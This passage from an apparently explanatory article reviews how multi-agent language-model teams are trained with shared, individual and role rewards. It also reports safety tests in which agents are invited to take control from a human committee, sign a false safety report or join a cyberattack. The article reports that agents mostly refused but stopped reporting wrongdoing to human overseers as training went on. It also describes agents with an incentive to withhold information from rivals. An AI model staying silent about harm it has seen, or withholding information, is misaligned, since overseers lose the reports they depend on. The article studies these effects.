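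Under individual reward, only the agent that reaches the exit earns anything, and the episode then ends. Announcing a branch can help the sender because it keeps rivals away. But an agent has some reason not to report dead ends, because doing so mainly helps rivals, who can skip them and may reach the exit first.

The scripted examples may explain why agents continued to report them. Both groups began with the same messages and an 84.9 percent success rate, and reinforcement learning added only about 5 percentage points in each. In the number task, agents had no examples to imitate and had to develop their own way of sharing. Training agents on individual reward without the examples would be a better test in the maze. The experiment left out the examples only for shared reward, and agents in that run reached a 13.5 percent success rate.

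Jha and colleagues point out that they used two tasks, small models and one training run per condition. The six random seeds behind each result vary the test but all use the same trained network, so another training run could turn out differently. This is a bigger concern for the maze, where the rewards differed by one point, than for the number task, where they differed by 80.

### Adding a reward for each role

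Other researchers give each agent more specific credit. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, trained each agent on

α × team reward + the agent's local reward

with α set to 1. In one team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward is the share of its own tests that a known correct program passes.

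Neither reward is enough on its own to train the tester. A test that every program passes earns the full local reward but finds no mistakes. The team reward encourages the tester to write tests that help the coder improve, but it also depends on the coder's skill, so it is a noisy measure of whether the tests were valid. Like the drones' individual rewards, the local reward measures how well an agent does its part of the team's work.

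Zhao and colleagues also have an agent write four responses to the same prompt at each turn. The learner compares only those four, so it doesn't compare a coder's response with a tester's, or a first attempt with a revision. The agents then continue from the best response.

In a path-finding task on a grid, one agent ran code and the other checked the results and chose the moves. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, two networks trained together solved 96 percent of the problems, while networks trained separately and then paired solved 16 percent. Swapping the roles of the jointly trained networks reduced their success rate to 6 percent, because each had learned only its own role.

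These comparisons show the value of training together, but not the value of mixing the rewards. Zhao and colleagues did not tune α. They would have to train the same teams on the team reward alone and on the local rewards alone to find out what each contributes.

### Training only the coordinator

Developers can also avoid the credit problem by training only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that divides up a task, creates helper agents and combines their results. The helpers run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, and the helpers' answers are part of the orchestrator's environment.

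The developers say they froze the helpers to avoid unclear credit and unstable training. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each helper did. With the helpers frozen, only one agent learns from the result.

The orchestrator's reward is

task result + λ₁ × (bonus for creating helpers) + λ₂ × (share of helpers' subtasks completed)

Without the first bonus, it tended to do everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. With only that bonus, it could create many helpers without dividing the work sensibly, so the second bonus rewards subtasks that helpers complete. The developers gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually only the task result was rewarded.

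They also limited the number of steps on the longest path through the work. For each stage, they counted the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the helper that took the most steps. If three helpers share 60 steps of work equally, the stage counts as 21 steps, including one by the orchestrator. If one helper does 50 steps and the others do 5 each, it counts as 51. The orchestrator can therefore get more done within the limit by dividing the work evenly.

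Frozen helpers cannot learn to be lazy or withhold information, but they also cannot learn to help one another. This set-up gives no evidence about whether shared reward makes a group cooperative, because only one agent learns. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator, with rewards for performance, low cost and well-formed plans. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5 can create up to 100 helpers, but the full details of its training are not public.

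### One reward for a whole organisation

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained every member of the team. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time, and can play every role in a small company. One copy acts as chief executive, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read everything its teammates have written.

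The team's reward is the sum of its members' rewards. The learner compares 16 attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Training covered 147 environments, including software projects and financial simulations. A time limit encouraged agents to work in parallel, and a penalty for hiring too few specialists ensured that the model practised teamwork.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. After training, a team with eight specialists scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average than a single agent. A single agent that could write as much as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of that gain but took about three times as long. Plain team-relative credit was therefore enough to train useful teams of up to nine agents. However, Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of data and doubt that the method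 alone will scale to hundreds of agents.

Teams also reorganised their work. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent. The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10 percent of runs at the start of training and about 60 percent near the end. In one run, a specialist noticed that a colleague's betting model was missing from the shared files, asked how it was going and offered to help.

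Longer runs explain some of this increase. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five, which gave agents more opportunities to offer help. At the same hourly rate, three more hours would have raised the share of runs with an offer from 10 to about 23 percent, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. Since teammates shared every reward, help that improved the team's result also raised the helper's own reward.

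### The same agents in new games

Zarov and colleagues then tested whether these habits carried over to social dilemmas the model had not been trained on. They ran each game with versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200.

In a public goods game, agents gave 49 percent of their money at training step 50 and 81 percent at step 100. Giving fell to 31 percent at step 150 and recovered to 50–53 percent by the end of training. Every version started generously, but later ones stopped giving as the game went on. In 71 percent of runs from step 150 onward, nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23 percent at step 100. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97 percent throughout training.

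The stag hunt had eight players and needed at least six to hunt the stag, while a hare hunter always got a payoff of 4. The share of agents who chose the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent. Agents talked more about the risk that too few others would join, but not more about their own interests. Nearly all the later agents mentioned the guaranteed payoff.

The fall affected some groups more than others. If each agent had chosen the stag independently with a probability of 56 percent, hunts would have succeeded in about 24 percent of rounds, but they succeeded in 49 percent. Some groups must have kept hunting while others gave up together, which would be expected if agents responded to what the others had done in earlier rounds.

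In another game, agents in two groups could keep tokens, give them to their own group, put them in a pool for everyone or spend them on attacking the other group. Spending on attacks fell from 56 percent at step 50 to about 2 percent, then rose to between 10 and 12 percent. Agents kept much of what they no longer spent on attacks and gave some to their own group, but they never put more than 1 percent into the common pool. Training on team reward therefore made the agents neither more hostile nor generous to outsiders.

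Cooperation held up better in two other tests. Agents who shared a fishery took close to the sustainable amount in every version, and the fish never ran out. In a scenario where two of eight crew members had to leave so that the others would have enough air, unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.20 per run. At step 200, however, two of 30 crews ran out of air because most of the members chosen by lot refused to go and nobody took their place.

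Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It survived where agents could enforce it or where it benefited them within the game, and declined where it depended on trust. This fits the earlier suggestion that training on shared reward in many environments may teach agents to find out what the reward depends on, rather than a general habit of contributing. The support is weak because giving rose before it fell and then partly recovered. The training also differed from the games in that members of an Avalon team never had to consider whether a colleague would gain by letting them down.

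### Refusing harm without reporting it

The researchers also put the agents in three situations where they could take part in something harmful, refuse, or report it to a human. They ran each version of the model 30 times in each situation.

| Situation | Refusal | Reports at step 50 | Lowest level of reporting | Reports at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | None of 2,400 agents took control | All runs | At most 7% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
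| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% |
| Joining a cyberattack to pass a test | Agents refused under pressure from others | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

Agents almost always refused to do harm. Reporting fell early and stayed low in the first and third situations. In the second, it was back at 68 percent by step 190 and then fell again. The difference in that situation's reporting rate between steps 50 and 200 could be due to chance.

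For most of training, agents saw the problem even when they did not report it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the people in charge in 97 to 100 percent of runs up to step 180, although almost no agents did so from step 150 onwards. By step 200, the share of runs in which an agent considered it had fallen to 70 percent. From step 186, the agents that urged the others to attack ran on a different version of the model, so this late drop may partly reflect a change in how they applied pressure, but that change cannot explain the earlier fall in reporting.

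Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents focused on their own team because training rewarded results within the team but never contact with anyone outside it. A message to a regulator takes time and brings the team no reward. But a single agent trained only to finish its task would also lose time and gain nothing by sending one. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier work in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options.

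The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no version of the organisation in which each agent learned only from its own rewards. It also had no single agent trained for as long in the same environments, which the researchers say they could not afford. If reporting fell just as far in both of these controls, the cause would be training that rewards only finishing the task, whoever gets the reward. If it fell only with the team reward, shared reward would be the more likely cause. The experiment's own comparisons begin at step 50, after a quarter of the training, so they do not show how willing the model was to cooperate or report before it had worked in a team.
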